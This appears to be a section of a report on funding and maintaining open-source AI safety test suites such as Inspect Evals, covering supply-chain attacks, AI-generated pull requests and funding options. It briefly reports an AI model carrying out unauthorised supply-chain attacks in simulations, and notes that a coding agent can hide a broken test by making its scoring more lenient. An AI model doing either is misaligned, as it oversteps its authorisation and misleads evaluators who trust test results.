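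Evaluation teams are vulnerable to the same method of attack, because their machines also hold access keys. The November release of Inspect Evals lists 15 direct dependencies and accepts any newer version of 14 of them. Someone installing it for the first time while a harmful version of one of those 14 was available could download that version, even if nobody at Generality Labs had made a mistake. The register doesn't remove this risk, because it pins the version of a test's own code but not necessarily of every package the test downloads.

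A team can record the exact version of every package and wait a few days before accepting a new one. A three-day wait would have avoided both bad versions of LiteLLM. It would also leave the team exposed to known flaws for three days after each security fix, so somebody has to read the announcements and make exceptions, which is another maintenance task.

AI agents could make these attacks take much less effort. The UK AI Security Institute reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out supply-chain attacks (attacks through software that other people rely on) in simulations, without authorisation. Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project, but someone with capable agents could work on hundreds at once.

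### Whether companies do it better

A vendor can fairly say that most of these failures happened at projects without a proper employer. A company can pay people to be on call, replace a maintainer who burns out and buy a security audit without waiting for a grant. The fate of Ingress NGINX supports this argument. F5, which owns the NGINX web server, has a different program for the same job, with a confusingly similar name and a paid edition. F5 still maintains that program because it has customers who would leave if it stopped.

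The LiteLLM attack suggests the opposite. A start-up runs LiteLLM, and Aqua Security owns Trivy. Both companies had paid staff, and Aqua sells protection against this sort of attack. But companies own many of the most popular packages, so attackers would often hit them even if their security were above average. A few famous cases can't show whether company-run projects suffer more or fewer attacks for their size.

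Companies are probably better at routine upkeep while the product earns money. There is much less reason to think they are better at resisting a determined attacker. Both advantages last only while the company wants to keep the tool, as Humanloop's customers found out. The number of paid people who know the code seems to matter more than who employs them. OpenSSL and Let's Encrypt got such people without a conventional vendor, though they still needed funding to pay them.

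### AI tools and the reviewing load

AI coding tools could in principle reduce the cost of maintenance. They can write a fix, update a test for a new version of Python or search the logs of a failed run. Inspect Evals' maintainers encourage their use. Contributors may submit AI-written code if a person has reviewed and tested it, and an AI model gives every pull request a first review. But the maintainers ask people to write their own replies to human reviewers, because they don't want to argue with an unlabelled chatbot.

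Most open-source maintainers who have written about maintenance this year describe more work. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* summarises the problem: "The cost to create has dropped but the cost to review has not." Neil (2026), a maintainer, describes getting more pull requests and far more reports of security flaws than a year earlier. In January, the drawing-software project tldraw decided to close pull requests from outsiders automatically. Danjou's *GitHub Is Thinking About Killing Pull Requests* reports that curl, a data-transfer program that runs on billions of devices, stopped offering rewards for security reports after fewer than 5% turned out to be real. At one point curl received seven reports in 16 hours.

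More contributions can leave a project worse off. Suppose a project gets 40 pull requests a month, each takes an hour to review, and 30 are good enough to accept. AI tools then raise the monthly total to 120, of which 45 are good enough.

| | Pull requests to review | Accepted | Review time | Time per accepted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 40 | 30 | 40 hours | 80 minutes |
| With AI tools | 120 | 45 | 120 hours | 160 minutes |
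| With AI tools and an automatic first check | 70 | 45 | 70 hours | 93 minutes |

The last row assumes, generously, that the automatic check rejects 50 of the 75 bad requests and none of the good ones. Even then, the maintainers need 30 more hours a month than before. The 15 extra improvements may well be worth having, but only if somebody pays for those hours. A project with a fixed budget has to ignore some requests, which may include good ones.

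AI coding tools help more when the people using them already know the code. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026), who created tldraw, says the project still accepts AI-written code and that he uses AI to write code himself, but he objects to code from strangers. If a maintainer can describe a bug to an AI model and get a fix in minutes, a stranger's fix saves hardly any time and still needs checking. A good bug report with logs is then more useful than a patch, and Inspect Evals now asks outsiders for such reports. ezyang (2026), who spent years reviewing outside contributions to the AI software PyTorch, also thinks projects should sharply change how they handle these contributions, given their current volume.

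AI can also find real flaws. In January 2026 OpenSSL fixed 12 security flaws in one release, all of which the company AISLE had found with its AI system. Knowledgeable people had checked those reports before submitting them, which was not true of most reports that curl received. The reports clearly helped OpenSSL, though its developers still had to write, test and publish the fixes.

AI tools should make it much cheaper to keep old safety tests running, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a test runs. It is harder to tell whether the test still measures what it is supposed to, since a coding agent can stop it from crashing by making its scoring more lenient, which looks like a repair. A funder who cut a project's staff because of these savings would be cutting the people who catch errors like this.

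### Five ways to pay and how each fails

The $50,000 appeal gives a rough idea of what decent maintenance costs. If £90,000 pays for about three posts for three months, the same posts cost £360,000 a year. That is a trivial sum for an AI developer or a government, but it is hard to find a funder that will pay it every year without wanting anything improper in return.

| Source | How it usually fails | Example |
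|---|---|---|
| Membership fees | The money goes to shared services, and nobody hires maintainers for a particular project | Ingress NGINX |
| Grants | They are short, and funders prefer new projects to upkeep | Anthony Duong's five unpaid months |
| Government contracts | One budget decision can cut the work or end it | Inspect Evals, CVE |
| Paid support and products | Customers pay for what they need, which may not be what everyone else needs | OpenSSL before Heartbleed |
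| Levies on AI developers | They need a law or a binding agreement, and the companies that pay may demand a say | None yet for safety tests |

Membership fees support a foundation more reliably than they support its projects. A company that pays $350,000 for a board seat can reasonably feel that it has done its share, even if none of the money goes to fixing bugs. A foundation can prevent this by setting aside part of each fee to pay named maintainers of the projects its members depend on most.

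Grants suit the start of a project and emergencies. Inspect Evals got bridge funding because regrantors could decide quickly and without a committee. That freedom also makes regrantors a poor source of long-term funding, since none of them was obliged to give again. Two of them made this point when they asked for a larger funder to take over.

Government contracts are probably the most natural way to fund tests that governments use, and they pay enough. The main problem in both cases here was timing. Arcadia Impact's contract lasted three months, so it had to start looking for the next one almost as soon as it signed. If the institute had paid the same annual sum under a three-year contract, the maintainers could have hired people.

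Selling products can bring in more money than any of these. Apollo Research (2026) became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose, in January because it saw fast-growing demand for its research and tests. It set up a separate team to sell safety products, beginning with a tool for monitoring AI agents. Sales may give it income that doesn't depend on grants, but its managers will eventually have to choose between a feature that a customer wants and a test that nobody pays for. OpenSSL's small team faced the same choice before 2014.

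A levy would require every large AI developer to contribute, so none could stop paying because it disliked the latest results. A cost of £360,000 a year, split equally among six developers, would be £60,000 each. US law already requires public companies and brokers to pay a similar fee, which funds the board that oversees company auditors. A levy would also address the free-riding that keeps small users from paying for a fork. But it needs a body to collect the money and decide who gets it, and the developers would certainly lobby that body. A voluntary version would be easier to start, but the developers with the most to hide could refuse to join or leave, as they could with an opt-in audit clearinghouse.

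No single funding source is safe, so a critical tool should have at least two that are unlikely to fail together, such as a long government contract and a levy. It also needs savings to pay for maintenance until a lost source is replaced. At £30,000 a month, six months of maintenance would cost £180,000. Inspect Evals had no such reserve in September 2025, and without the bridge money, most of its reviews and bug fixes could have stopped within weeks.
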